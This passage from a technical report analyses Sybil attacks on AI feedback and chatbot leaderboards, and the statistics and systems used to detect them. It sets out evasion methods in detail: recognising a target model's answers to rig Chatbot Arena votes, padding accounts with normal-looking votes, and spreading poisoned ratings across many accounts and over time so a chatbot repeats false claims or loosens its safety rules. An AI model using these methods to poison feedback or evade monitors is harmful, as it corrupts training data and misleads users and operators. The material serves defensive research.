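Now suppose the attacker keeps the total number of ratings, Mk, the same but divides them among ten times as many accounts. The push, S, stays the same, but the evidence against each account falls to a tenth because each has a tenth as many ratings. The total evidence is as strong as before, but an operator can add it up only by knowing which accounts belong together, and the accounts' separate records don't contain that information.

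Take a claim that 34% of honest users approve of, and an attacker who gives it 300 upvotes. If they all come from one account, the evidence is overwhelming. An honest user would upvote 300 times in a row with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁴⁰, which corresponds to 324 nats. (This is the exact figure. The formula above is an approximation for small shifts and gives 291.)

Suppose instead that the 300 upvotes come from 300 accounts, one each, among a million honest users who also give one rating each, on various targets, and upvote about 34% of the time. A Sybil account is then only 1/0.34, or about 2.9, times as likely to upvote as an honest one, which is about 1.1 nats of evidence. About 340,000 honest users have the same record as a Sybil account, a single upvote, so suspending everyone with that record would remove more than 1,100 honest users for every Sybil account.

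The attack is much easier to see in the ratings of its target. If 1,000 of the honest ratings concern the claim, about 340 of them are approvals, and the attacker's 300 approvals bring the total to 640 in 1,300 ratings. Honest users alone would have given about 442 approvals in 1,300 ratings, with a standard deviation of 17, so the total is 11.6 standard deviations too high. The operator has to check each target separately, because the same surplus of 198 approvals is less than half a standard deviation among all the ratings on the system.

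Checking many targets at once produces more false alarms, but 11.6 standard deviations is far above the threshold needed to keep them rare. An operator checking 100,000 targets could set the threshold at 4.9 standard deviations and expect a false alarm in only about one sweep in 20. On this target, about 120 Sybil upvotes would trigger the alarm.

Real opinions vary more than this. If honest approval typically varied by four percentage points from one target to another, the surplus would be only 3.6 standard deviations and would not trigger the alarm. Genuine enthusiasm can also produce a surplus, and a surplus doesn't identify which accounts are Sybils. Of the 640 accounts that upvoted the claim, 340 belong to honest people, so suspending all 640 would punish more honest users than Sybil accounts.

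### Knowing that some accounts are dishonest without knowing which

Statisticians have worked out when one can tell that a large group contains a few abnormal members, and how much more it takes to identify them. The main result is in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004). Donoho and Jin had other uses in mind, such as spotting early signs of a biological attack in scattered health data, but the mathematics also applies to accounts that each have a fair number of ratings.

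Give each of n accounts a score, the number of standard deviations by which its approvals exceed what an honest user would give. Honest accounts have scores that average 0 and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A small fraction ε of accounts belong to an attacker, and their scores average μ instead. In the notation used earlier, μ is d√(k/(p(1 − p))), and the evidence E is μ²/2. Donoho and Jin describe the rarity of the abnormal scores by a number β and their strength by a number r:

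$$\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2r\log n}$$

They give the boundary between what is detectable and what is not as

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34 \\[2pt] \bigl(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\,\bigr)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

If r is above ρ*(β), some test can tell whether any abnormal accounts are present, with error rates that shrink to zero as n grows. If r is below ρ*(β), every test eventually does no better than random guessing as n grows.

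Identifying the abnormal accounts takes stronger evidence than detecting that some exist. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) describes a range, with r between ρ*(β) and β, in which one can detect that abnormal cases exist but cannot separate them from normal ones. In that range, any attempt to sort the accounts makes about as many mistakes as there are abnormal accounts, so it does no better than flagging none. Once r exceeds β, one can identify almost all of the abnormal accounts, and above (1 + √(1 − β))², one can identify every one without error.

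The condition r > β means that the evidence against an account, in nats, must exceed log(1/ε), so the rarer dishonest accounts are, the stronger the evidence must be. If 300 of a million accounts are Sybils, ε is about 1/3,333 and the evidence must exceed about 8.1 nats. The table applies the formulas to this case, but the figures are only rough guides because the formulas describe what happens as n grows without limit.

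| What the operator wants to do | Average shift needed in a Sybil account's score | Evidence per account |
|---|---|---|
| Tell that some accounts are abnormal | 1.6 standard deviations | 1.2 nats |
| Name almost all of them | 4.0 standard deviations | 8.1 nats |
| Name all of them without error | 8.6 standard deviations | 37 nats |

It therefore takes repeated use to identify a Sybil account. If each of the 300 Sybil accounts upvoted eight times where honest users approve 34% of the time, each account would produce 8.6 nats of evidence. Among a million honest users who also rated eight times, only about 180 would approve every time by chance, so most accounts with eight approvals out of eight would be Sybils.

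Donoho and Jin tested their method, higher criticism, on a million simulated scores, 1,000 of which they had shifted upward by about two standard deviations. The method builds on an idea that the statistician John Tukey taught with a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, then learns that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Higher criticism compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance at many significance levels, and keeps the largest surplus. Using it doesn't require knowing in advance how many scores are abnormal or how large the shift is.

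In their simulation, the most informative scores are those beyond about four standard deviations, roughly twice the size of the shift. About 23 normal scores should lie beyond that point by chance, along with about 21 shifted ones. Finding 44 scores when only 23 are expected is strong evidence that something is wrong. But about half of those 44 are normal, and nearly 980 of the 1,000 shifted scores fall below that point. Lowering the cutoff to two standard deviations would catch half of the shifted scores, along with about 21,000 normal ones.

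The method of pooling also matters. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine tests, adds up the logarithms of their p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing unusual is going on. Donoho and Jin prove that it fails in this setting, because a few weak signals are lost in a sum over so many normal accounts. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), they describe the evidence their own method is meant to detect as substantial in total but "diffuse, individually very weak".

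An operator in this middle range can estimate the size of an attack as well as detect it. Cai, Jin and Low (2007) showed in *Estimation and confidence sets for sparse normal mixtures* that wherever abnormal cases are detectable, their fraction of the total can also be estimated. In principle, then, an operator could learn that about one account in a thousand is dishonest and hold back a training run, without being able to suspend anyone fairly.

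All this assumes that the operator knows how honest scores vary and that honest accounts act independently. Shared tastes and news events violate both assumptions. It also assumes that each account gives enough ratings for its score to be roughly normally distributed, which a single yes-or-no rating is not. Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2013) proved in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* that when each unit has only one yes-or-no observation, every test is powerless, however strong the effect. Their result applies when "yes" and "no" are equally likely to begin with and the abnormal units may lean either way, so the overall total doesn't help. Sybil accounts that all favour one answer raise that answer's total, so the surplus on a single target is visible even when each account rates once.

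### Tests of individual voters on Chatbot Arena

Single-user detection in AI is best documented for public chatbot rankings, because their operators have published the tests. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a check on each internet address that sent votes to LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. The check calculates a p-value for each vote by comparing it with earlier votes on the same pair of models. It then combines the address's p-values using Fisher's method and compares the result with a threshold at five randomly chosen points in the address's voting history. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, adopted the same check.

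This check has almost no power against someone who votes once. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of flagging an honest voter, a single vote is flagged only when its p-value is 1% or lower. Votes between two competent chatbots are rarely that surprising. Chiang and colleagues tested the check on 25 anomalous users and 25 normal ones, but they picked normal users with at least 50 votes each, when the site's average was 2.7 votes per user.

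*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., January 2025) examined how an attacker might promote a model on Chatbot Arena and what could stop it. Members of the Chatbot Arena team worked on the study and reported knowing of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The attacker must first identify which anonymous answers come from the target model. With well-chosen prompts, a simple program that counted the words in an answer could do this with over 95% accuracy for most models. The simulated attacker then voted for the target whenever it appeared and otherwise did not vote.

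The researchers added these votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones. They counted votes separately from interactions, which include every match the attacker entered, whether or not the attacker voted in it. The last column below shows how many accounts the attacker would need if each could enter ten matches.

| Change in the model's rank | Votes | Interactions | Accounts at ten interactions each |
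|---|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 20,600 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 | 8,500 |

Low-ranked models were easier to move, mainly because they had fewer honest votes to outweigh. The model in 129th place had 2,443 votes, while the one in fifth place had 47,703. An attacker needs far more interactions than votes because the target model appears in only a small share of matches, about one in 66 for the climb from fifth place to first.

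Huang and colleagues also designed a test of individual users. The operator uses past data to estimate how likely a normal user would be to cast each of an account's votes, then multiplies these probabilities together. The operator then simulates many normal accounts with the same number of votes and flags the real account if its record is among the least likely 1%. Even if the model of normal voting is perfect, this flags about 1% of honest users. Among the 477,322 people in the voting data, that would be nearly 4,800 honest accounts wrongly flagged as manipulators.

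The test caught attackers who voted at random in matches without the target, because real users tend to prefer the stronger model. But the site publishes its ranking, so an attacker can look up which of two models ranks higher and vote for it. In the experiments, attackers who did this easily avoided detection. Only their votes for the target were dishonest, and those were a small part of each account's record.

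In response, Huang and colleagues proposed publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking. The operator adds random noise to the models' scores before releasing them and keeps the true scores private. An attacker who copies the published order also copies its errors, so the operator can test whether an account's votes fit the altered scores better than the true ones. More noise made attackers easier to detect but also made the ranking less accurate, which is a problem for a site whose purpose is to rank models accurately. The researchers measured this loss of accuracy as the average change in a model's rank.

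Attackers could get round this defence too by judging the other models' answers on their merits, or having a language model do it, so they would not copy the published errors. The proposal also gives each user altered rankings. If the noise differed from user to user, someone with many accounts could remove most of it by averaging the rankings. Huang and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could hire many people to cast legitimate-looking votes and escape detection entirely.

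*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same check against attackers who also exploit matches that don't include the model they are promoting. The check worked against the original version of the strongest attack. But when the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the promoted model kept more than 85% of its gain in rank. Another version, which relied only on published scores, was hard to detect even without the normal-looking votes.

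The formula for E helps explain why mixing in normal votes works. If an account's push is s = kd, the evidence against it is

$$E \approx \frac{s\,d}{2p(1-p)}.$$

An account can achieve the same push with half the bias and twice as many ratings, which halves the evidence. That alone would not explain such a large drop in detection, but a test with a fixed threshold can fail abruptly when the evidence falls just below the threshold.

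Min and colleagues note that an attacker with several accounts weakens any check on individual users, so they also tried filtering votes. Their filter discards a vote for the weaker model when past results put the stronger model's chance of winning above a set threshold. At the strictest threshold, 70%, their two main attacks still raised a model by six and seven places, compared with ten and nine at the loosest. A filter like this also discards honest votes from people who disagree with the majority, which makes the ranking harder to change even when it should change.

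### What single-user checks still achieve

These checks can still make an attack more expensive, even when they can't prevent it. Huang and colleagues calculate the attacker's total cost as

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where N is the number of actions the attack requires and m is the most that one account can perform before a limit or a check stops it. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. The other terms are the cost of each account, the cost of each action, and the one-off cost of building the program that recognises the target model.

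Without any defences, an attacker can do everything from one account, and each action costs almost nothing. The only significant expense is then the recognition program, which the researchers priced at no more than $440. That was not the actual price of attacking Chatbot Arena, because the site already had bot protection, checks for malicious users and limits on activity when the researchers published their figures. It was also adding logins and further tests to keep out bots.

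If each account were limited to ten interactions, an attacker would need 20,600 accounts to move a model from fifth place to first. Verifying accounts is one way to make each one more expensive, and every dollar added per account would add $20,600 to the cost of the attack. The limit has to cover interactions, not just votes. If it covered only votes, 313 accounts would be enough, because the attacker could enter matches freely and vote only when the target model appeared.

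Tight limits also affect honest users. Huang and colleagues suggest basing m on normal users' activity, for instance the median, but about half of honest users are more active than that. They also warn that requiring a login may change who votes and how, because some people behave differently when they aren't anonymous.

They also propose rejecting or discounting prompts that someone has used before. The attacker would then need a new recognition program for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, or some $450,000 for the 206,000 interactions in the example. Min and colleagues' results suggest the real cost would be much lower, because their program could identify models from answers to prompts that were not in its training data. In a small trial on real answers from the site, it recognised at least 22 of 30 for each of three models.

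Per-account limits offer much less protection to a chatbot that trains on its users' ratings, because the attack can be far smaller. Hillel and colleagues used only 200 poisoned ratings in their standard experiment, and the attacker could find something useful to rate in nearly every conversation. An attacker could submit 200 ratings from 20 accounts at ten ratings each, or from 100 accounts at two each. With two ratings, each account would have a shorter record than those of many ordinary customers.

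Checks on behaviour and limits on activity work better together, because a limit stops the attacker from hiding biased ratings among a large number of normal ones. Suppose an operator suspends any account once the evidence against it reaches T nats, and also allows at most m ratings per account. Combining the earlier formulas, the most that an account can push without suspension is, on average, about

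$$s_{\max} \approx \sqrt{2p(1-p)\,m\,T}$$

up to the point where it approves of everything. With honest approval at 34% and a threshold of 8 nats, an attacker who wanted the same surplus of 198 approvals as in the earlier example would need four accounts if each could give 1,000 ratings, 11 at a limit of 100, and about 33 at a limit of ten. At one rating each, the attacker would need 300 accounts, and the behavioural check would no longer contribute anything because no account could reach the threshold.

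Running 300 accounts is more work than running one, and it creates evidence that a single account would not. The accounts have to favour the same answer, and unless the attacker is careful, they may also be active at the same times or use the same machines. An operator can look for these similarities by comparing accounts.

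## Detecting groups of accounts that act together

Cross-account detection means looking for relations between accounts, such as shared targets, timing or machines. These relations can be suspicious even when each account looks ordinary on its own. It isn't unusual for a customer to rate an answer about a small company, or to rate something at four in the morning. But if 300 customers rate answers about the same five small companies, always at four in the morning, they are probably acting together.

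Comparing accounts can therefore show the operator which records to add together when an attacker has split the ratings among many accounts.

### How many targets honest accounts share

Suppose a million accounts each rate 20 items, picked at random from 100,000. Two honest accounts then share 20 × 20/100,000 = 0.004 items on average. The probability that they share exactly k is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{99{,}980}{20-k}}{\binom{100{,}000}{20}}$$

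A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so some will certainly overlap by chance. Multiplying P(k) by the number of pairs gives the expected number of honest pairs at each level of overlap.

| Items in common | Expected honest pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 billion |
| 2 | 3.6 million |
| 3 | 3,900 |
| 4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.0014 |

If accounts chose items at random, even one pair with five items in common would be surprising. An attacker whose 300 accounts all rate the same five items, plus 15 random ones each, creates 44,850 such pairs, even though three-quarters of each account's ratings are random, like an honest user's.

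But real users don't pick items at random. Suppose half of each account's ratings go to 100 popular items and the other half to the remaining 99,900. Two honest accounts then share about one item on average, and about 340 million honest pairs share five or more, so the attacker's 44,850 pairs no longer stand out.

Detection methods therefore often give more weight to rare targets. If a fraction q of all accounts rate an item, an unrelated account has probability q of having rated it too, whereas an account following the same plan is certain to have done so. A shared item therefore provides up to log(1/q) nats of evidence that two accounts belong together. In the example, one account in ten rates each popular item, so sharing one provides 2.3 nats. About one in 10,000 rates each rare item, so sharing one provides 9.2. Singling out one pair among 500 billion takes roughly 27 nats. Five shared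 rare items exceed that with 46, while five shared popular items fall short with about 12.

This calculation is useful against attacks on AI feedback because questions with few ratings are the easiest to attack, and unrelated accounts rarely rate the same ones. However, it assumes that honest accounts choose questions independently, which people with the same job or hobby don't do.

### "Not spam" votes

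The closest precedent for a Sybil attack on a chatbot's feedback comes from webmail. Email providers train their spam filters partly on users' reports, and moving a message out of the junk folder is in effect a vote that it isn't spam. In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others for allegedly exploiting this. According to *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), the company alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that an associate of Mizhen's had defended the messages by pointing out how many users moved them to their inboxes, which meant using the votes allegedly intended to mislead the filter as evidence that people wanted the mail.

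Spammers later automated the trick. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, examined four months of voting data from a large webmail provider and found bots using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes caused the filter to mislabel the messages, so the spammers' servers could keep sending for longer. The researchers called this a vote gaming attack. They developed a detection method based on clustering, which groups accounts with similar activity. It identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

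They describe this as nearly ten times more effective than existing clustering methods, which were designed to find hijacked accounts that send spam. That difference in purpose probably explains much of the improvement, since an account can vote without sending anything. BotGraph, one of those earlier methods, linked accounts through the IP addresses they used but relied on their email-sending behaviour to limit false positives.

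A false positive rate is normally the share of all honest accounts checked that are wrongly flagged. At a provider with 100 million honest users, a rate of 0.17% would mean wrongly flagging 170,000 of them.

*EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015), which criticizes BotGraph, compared single-user and cross-account detection on the same kind of data. It examined a day's email from 21 million accounts at a webmail service. Among the accounts that had clearly sent spam, 66,509 used a single internet address and 103,918 used two or more. The provider typically suspended the single-address accounts within a day, while accounts accessed from many addresses could last a week.

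Flagging every account with several addresses would not have worked, because many people read their mail on both a phone and a computer. Of the accounts that used two or more addresses, 77% had sent no spam. Even with a threshold of ten addresses, 32% of the flagged accounts were false positives.

EvilCohort instead counts how many addresses each pair of accounts has in common. It drops accounts with only a few addresses, links the rest in a network where more shared addresses make a stronger link, and uses a standard algorithm to find tightly connected groups. This works because attackers have a limited number of infected machines and use them to log in to the same accounts repeatedly. Over five months, the system found more than a million malicious accounts on the webmail service and four social networks. It needs only a record of which account connected from which address, so a chatbot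 operator could apply the same method to logins.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reported at least four large attempts, successful or not, to skew Gmail's spam filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In these attempts, groups of spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein also warned operators not to assume that whoever benefits from fake feedback is behind it, because Google had seen many cases in which attackers promoted legitimate content to hide their involvement or to get innocent users punished. An operator may therefore have good reason to discard a group's ratings without knowing who controls the accounts.

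### CopyCatch and lockstep likes

Facebook had a similar problem with people who inflated a Page's Like count. An account can like each Page only once, so this takes many accounts, and because accounts are hard to get, spammers use the same ones for many Pages. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm to find the resulting lockstep behaviour, in which several accounts act on the same targets at nearly the same times. The algorithm uses only a record of who liked which Page and when.

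The operator chooses a minimum number of accounts n, a number of Pages m and a time allowance Δt. A group is suspicious if at least n accounts liked the same m Pages and, for each Page, all their Likes fall within a window of length 2Δt. Each Page has its own window, so a group that likes one Page on Monday and another on Thursday still qualifies. A looser version requires each account to match only a fraction ρ of the Pages, so if m is 10 and ρ is 0.8, an account needs to have liked only eight of the Pages within their windows.

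No known method can find every such group exactly in a network as large as Facebook's in a reasonable time. CopyCatch starts from a guess and improves it:

1. Take a set of m Pages with a provisional time for each, and find the accounts that liked enough of them at about those times.
2. For each Page in turn, move the time window to where it captures the most of these accounts and their Likes.
3. Replace a Page with another one if the new Page covers every account the old one did and adds further matching Likes.
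4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Beutel and colleagues prove that no step can make the result worse, so the search must end, though it may miss a larger group elsewhere. Facebook therefore ran many searches in parallel. By 2013 it was searching a network of more than a billion users and billions of Likes.

An attacker who knows the settings can avoid detection by using fewer than n accounts, or by using any number of accounts to like fewer than m Pages. Beutel and colleagues show that the rule still severely limits attackers who follow a simple greedy strategy, and that finding the best strategy is a hard mathematical problem. These limits restrict a business that sells Likes for hundreds of Pages much more than someone who wants a chatbot to repeat one false claim, because the second attacker has only one target. Setting m to 1 would not solve this, since the algorithm would then flag any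 n people who happened to rate the same thing in the same window.

### SynchroTrap and timed actions

CopyCatch works for actions that an account can take only once per target. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) also covers repeated actions, such as uploading photos or logging in. In one of its examples, 450 accounts advertised diet pills on Facebook by uploading photos from a small set of internet addresses, often at the same times. The uploads of 450 ordinary accounts came from many more addresses and were spread across the week.

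Their system, SynchroTrap, records each action as an account, a time and what they call a constraint object, which is something the attacker can't easily vary. For spam photos it might be the internet address, and for fake followers on Instagram it is the account they follow. Two actions by different accounts match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity between accounts i and j over a longer period, such as a week, is

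$$\mathrm{Sim}(i,j) = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}$$

where A_i and A_j are the two accounts' actions, and the top line counts matched pairs. If each account uploads 20 photos and 15 of them match, the similarity is 15/(20 + 20 − 15) = 0.6.

SynchroTrap then builds clusters by joining two groups of accounts whenever any member of one is similar enough to any member of the other. Two dissimilar accounts can therefore end up in the same cluster if a chain of similar accounts connects them. The system marks a cluster as malicious if it exceeds a size that the operator sets. To limit computation, it compares only accounts that share a constraint object, and it processes the data in hourly or daily portions before adding up the results.

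Facebook and Instagram used SynchroTrap for more than ten months. In one month it uncovered over two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns. Security specialists checked a random sample of the accounts and found that more than 99% were malicious. That figure is the system's precision, the share of flagged accounts that were malicious. It does not measure how many malicious accounts the system missed.

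Cao and colleagues suggest economic reasons why attackers' accounts act at the same time. Attackers often rent machines by the hour or use infected ones that may go offline at any time, and their customers order a certain number of Likes or followers by a deadline. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot may have no customer or deadline.

The researchers also show that SynchroTrap limits how fast attackers can act, even with unlimited accounts. In a simplified version, two accounts match if they act on the same target within an hour of each other, and no accounts may match. The attacker can then act on each target only about 24 times a day. That is too slow for someone selling 10,000 followers within a week. But the attacker in the standard experiment by Hillel and colleagues needed only 200 ratings, which would take less than nine days at that rate.

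### FRAUDAR and camouflage

Attackers can also try to hide by rating popular items that have nothing to do with their targets. FRAUDAR, an algorithm published in 2016, finds groups of accounts in a way that makes this camouflage useless. It ignores time and looks for a dense block, meaning a set of accounts and targets with unusually many ratings between them. The score of a block S is

$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\frac{1}{\log(d_j+5)}$$

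where |S| is the number of accounts and targets in the block, the sum covers every rating that an account i in the block gave to a target j in the block, and d_j is the total number of ratings that target has. The logarithm gives ratings of popular targets less weight. A rating of an item with 100,000 ratings counts for 0.09, and a rating of an item with 100 counts for 0.21.

The algorithm starts with all accounts and targets. It repeatedly removes the account or target that contributes least to the total weight, rescores the remaining block after each removal, and returns the highest-scoring block it found. That block's score is always at least half the highest possible score.

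If the attacker's accounts also rate a thousand popular songs, their block's score stays the same. Those ratings go to items outside the block, so they change neither the number of accounts and targets inside it nor the weight of the ratings between them. For the same reason, a hijacked account's honest history doesn't lower the score either.

This leads to a limit on how much an undetected group can do. Suppose a accounts gave E ratings to b targets, and at least a share λ of each target's ratings came from the group. No target can then have more than a/λ ratings, so each of the group's ratings has a weight of at least 1/log(a/λ + 5). If ĝ is the score of the block that FRAUDAR returns, no block can score more than 2ĝ, and therefore

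$$E \le 2\,\hat g\,(a+b)\,\log\!\left(\frac{a}{\lambda}+5\right).$$

A group that gives more ratings than this can't go undetected when FRAUDAR returns a block with score ĝ. How strict the limit is depends on how dense honest activity is. In the earlier example, a million accounts each rate 20 of 100,000 items at random, and as a single block they score about 3.4. If 300 Sybil accounts all rate the same ten items, their block scores only 1.6, so FRAUDAR would return the honest block instead. The Sybil accounts can give those ten items only 3,000 ratings, well below the limit of about 13,000. They would need to share about 23 targets before their block outscored the honest one.

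An operator can make the Sybil block easier to find by searching one subject at a time. Among 1,000 related items that include the ten targets, honest accounts average 0.2 ratings each and their densest blocks score roughly 0.4, while the Sybil block still scores 1.6. This works only if the operator groups the items so that the attacker's targets fall under the same subject.

In another test, on a network of Twitter followers with 1.47 billion links, FRAUDAR picked out a block of more than 4,000 accounts. Most of them had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

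### Applying these methods to AI assistants

Each of these methods depends on identifying when two accounts have acted on the same thing. A Facebook Page has an identification number, but chatbot users write their own prompts and the model words its answer differently each time, so the operator has to decide which ratings concern the same subject. One way is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and group the texts whose embeddings are close.

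Honest accounts overlap far more often when these groups are broad. If an operator merged the 100,000 items in the first example into 1,000 broad subjects, and each account still rated 20 different subjects, about 12 million honest pairs would share five or more. With the original 100,000 items, the expected number was 0.0014. But if the groups were very narrow, an attacker could easily reword a prompt so that it fell into a different one.

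Attackers can word their prompts in many ways, but to promote a false claim they have to approve answers that contain it. An operator could therefore compare the claims in highly rated answers and pay less attention to the prompts. This should work better for invented facts than for the insecure code that Hillel and colleagues also tested. Programs written for different purposes might share only a missing security check, and the operator would have to know to look for it.

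Ratings are also scarcer on chatbots than on social networks. Han and colleagues reported a rate of one heart per thousand messages for Meta AI. At that rate, someone who received 20 messages a day would leave about seven hearts a year, so many accounts would have too few ratings to compare. Systems like EvilCohort can use the operator's other records, such as login times and internet addresses. Comparing the content of conversations is more intrusive, because people tell chatbots things they would not put on a public Page.

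Few outsiders can test these methods on chatbot feedback, because chatbot companies keep their logs private. Facebook employees helped develop CopyCatch and SynchroTrap and had Facebook's data to work with. Their results are good evidence that cross-account detection works on large social networks, but error rates on chatbot feedback might be quite different.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring AI systems for some of the same signals. Its example is a travel assistant that learns from ratings which flight providers its users prefer. An attacker uses a network of bots to give five stars when the assistant picks a fraudulent provider and one star when it picks a legitimate one. The paper recommends recording each source's authority and how fast it submits feedback. It also recommends checking for ratings that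 arrive at regular intervals and for sudden changes within a group of users, such as a fivefold increase in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region.

They also suggest a signal that doesn't require finding the accounts. In their second example, automated accounts make borderline requests, reward the assistant for complying and penalise it for refusing. The operator can check whether answers with lower safety scores are receiving higher ratings. That could reveal an attempt to weaken safety rules even if each account were used only once. It would not help much against a false claim about a company's earnings, because a safety classifier is unlikely to give such a claim a low score.

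Zhang and colleagues argue for monitoring but do not measure how often these signals would catch an attack or raise a false alarm. An attacker can easily avoid some of the signals, for instance by changing a line of code to replace fixed intervals with random ones.

### Accounts with little in common

Accounts that an attacker uses only once have no shared history. If 300 Sybil accounts each approve the same false claim and do nothing else, the only activity they share is that approval, and they also share it with every honest person who approved the claim. To tell the Sybil accounts from the honest ones, the operator would need some other link, such as a common machine or a burst of registrations on the same day.

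Whether a second rating from each account exposes the group depends on how the accounts choose the second item. If all 300 Sybil accounts rated the same two obscure items, they would be easy to find, because in the random example with two ratings per account, only about 100 honest pairs in the whole population would share both items. But if each Sybil account chose its second item at random, almost no two of them would share anything beyond the main target.

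Attackers can also spread their ratings over time. If 300 accounts each rate a target at a random moment over 30 days, any two of them have only a 0.3% chance of acting within an hour of each other. Extending the matching window to a day raises this to about 6.6%, but it also produces many more matches between honest accounts. Spreading out the ratings does little to weaken the attack if the operator collects ratings for months and trains on them all at once. It weakens the attack more when the operator updates the model every few hours, because each update then contains only a few of the attacker's ratings and honest users have more time to counteract them.

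Attackers can also use language models to vary the accounts' behaviour. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent4SR, a system that creates fake customers for a recommendation system. Older attacks typically filled in a fake account's history using a fixed rule, such as random ratings near the average. Agent4SR instead uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to invent people who might like the target product, each with an age, an occupation, interests and reviewing habits, and then selects a varied set of them. Each fake account rates other products according to its persona's tastes, and it keeps a memory of its earlier ratings so that its behaviour stays consistent.

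Gu and colleagues tested Agent4SR on three sets of Amazon ratings, adding fake users equal to 5% of the real ones. On the book data, with a recommender that used only ratings, the target appeared in 18.9% of top-ten lists, compared with 10.0% for an attack that used random ratings. The effect was much smaller on two recommenders that also used review text, at about 1% or less for books. Two existing methods for detecting fake users both had their lowest precision (the share of flagged users that are fake) and recall (the share of fake users that are flagged) on Agent4SR's accounts.

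They attribute this to how closely the personas imitate real customers. But every fake user gave the target product a high rating, so the accounts had at least one obvious thing in common. The book data contained 3,441 real users, so the attack added about 172 fake ones, and the average book had only 12 ratings. Counting the ratings for each book would have shown that something was wrong with the target, but it would not have separated the fake users from real users who liked the book.

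The experiment also took place entirely in simulation, with no login records, so it can't show whether shared machines would expose someone running 172 personas on a real website. A language model can make each persona behave differently, but the attacker still has to obtain an account for each one.

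## Making accounts scarce: verification, trust networks and proof of personhood

An attacker who uses each account only once or twice is hard to detect by comparing accounts, but needs many of them. An operator can therefore also limit attacks at registration, by making it hard for one person to open more than a few accounts.

### Why a better vote count is not enough

Some voting rules give nobody a reason to vote twice, and using one would be simpler than restricting registration, but these rules hardly respond to voters. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) describes the rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, and under which nobody ever gains by staying away or by adding votes. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers. If even one voter disagrees,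 it tosses a coin between the two.

The reason is easiest to see with two options. Let P(a, b) be the probability that option A wins when it has a votes and option B has b. If a second vote from the same person never helps, then adding a vote for A can't raise P once A has at least one. If turning up to vote never hurts, adding a vote can't lower P either. Every vote for A after the first therefore changes nothing, and

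$$P(100,1) = P(99,1) = \dots = P(1,1) = \tfrac12.$$

A second account adds the same amount to the count whether it belongs to the same person or a new one, so a rule based on the count can't ignore duplicate accounts without also ignoring new people.

Charging for extra votes helps. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that winning is worth 1 to each voter, that the first vote is free and that every further vote costs c, perhaps the effort of opening another email account. The most responsive rule that still gives no single voter a reason to cheat is

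$$P(a,b) = \min\{1,\ \tfrac12 + c\,(a-b)\} \quad\text{for } a \ge b > 0.$$

If c is 0.15, a lead of three votes to one gives A an 80% chance of winning. One more vote would add at most 15 percentage points, which is no more than the vote costs. The rule leaves the result to chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c) votes. Large electorates rarely split that evenly, so the majority's choice becomes almost certain to win as the number of voters grows.

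In an attack on a chatbot, however, c may be tiny, because it is the price of an account divided by the value of winning. Suppose a company would gain $100,000 if a chatbot recommended its product, and an account costs $1. Then c is 0.00001, and an answer is certain to win only if it leads by at least 50,000 votes. If 40 people chose the correct answer and one chose the false one, the correct answer would win 50.04% of the time.

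Attackers who share costs are even harder to deter. Suppose the vote is tied at two each and c, the cost of an extra vote, is 0.15. If A's two supporters each add a vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each of them pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.30. Wagman and Conitzer also found the most responsive rule that resists such coalitions, but its results again depend little on what voters want. With c at 0.1 and two-thirds of a large electorate in favour of A, A wins only about 57% of the time.

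These theorems use a strict standard, under which nobody can ever gain from a false vote, whatever everyone else does. An operator willing to accept some risk can use a more responsive rule, but would still need information besides the votes to know how many people cast them.

### Puzzles, vouching and reputation

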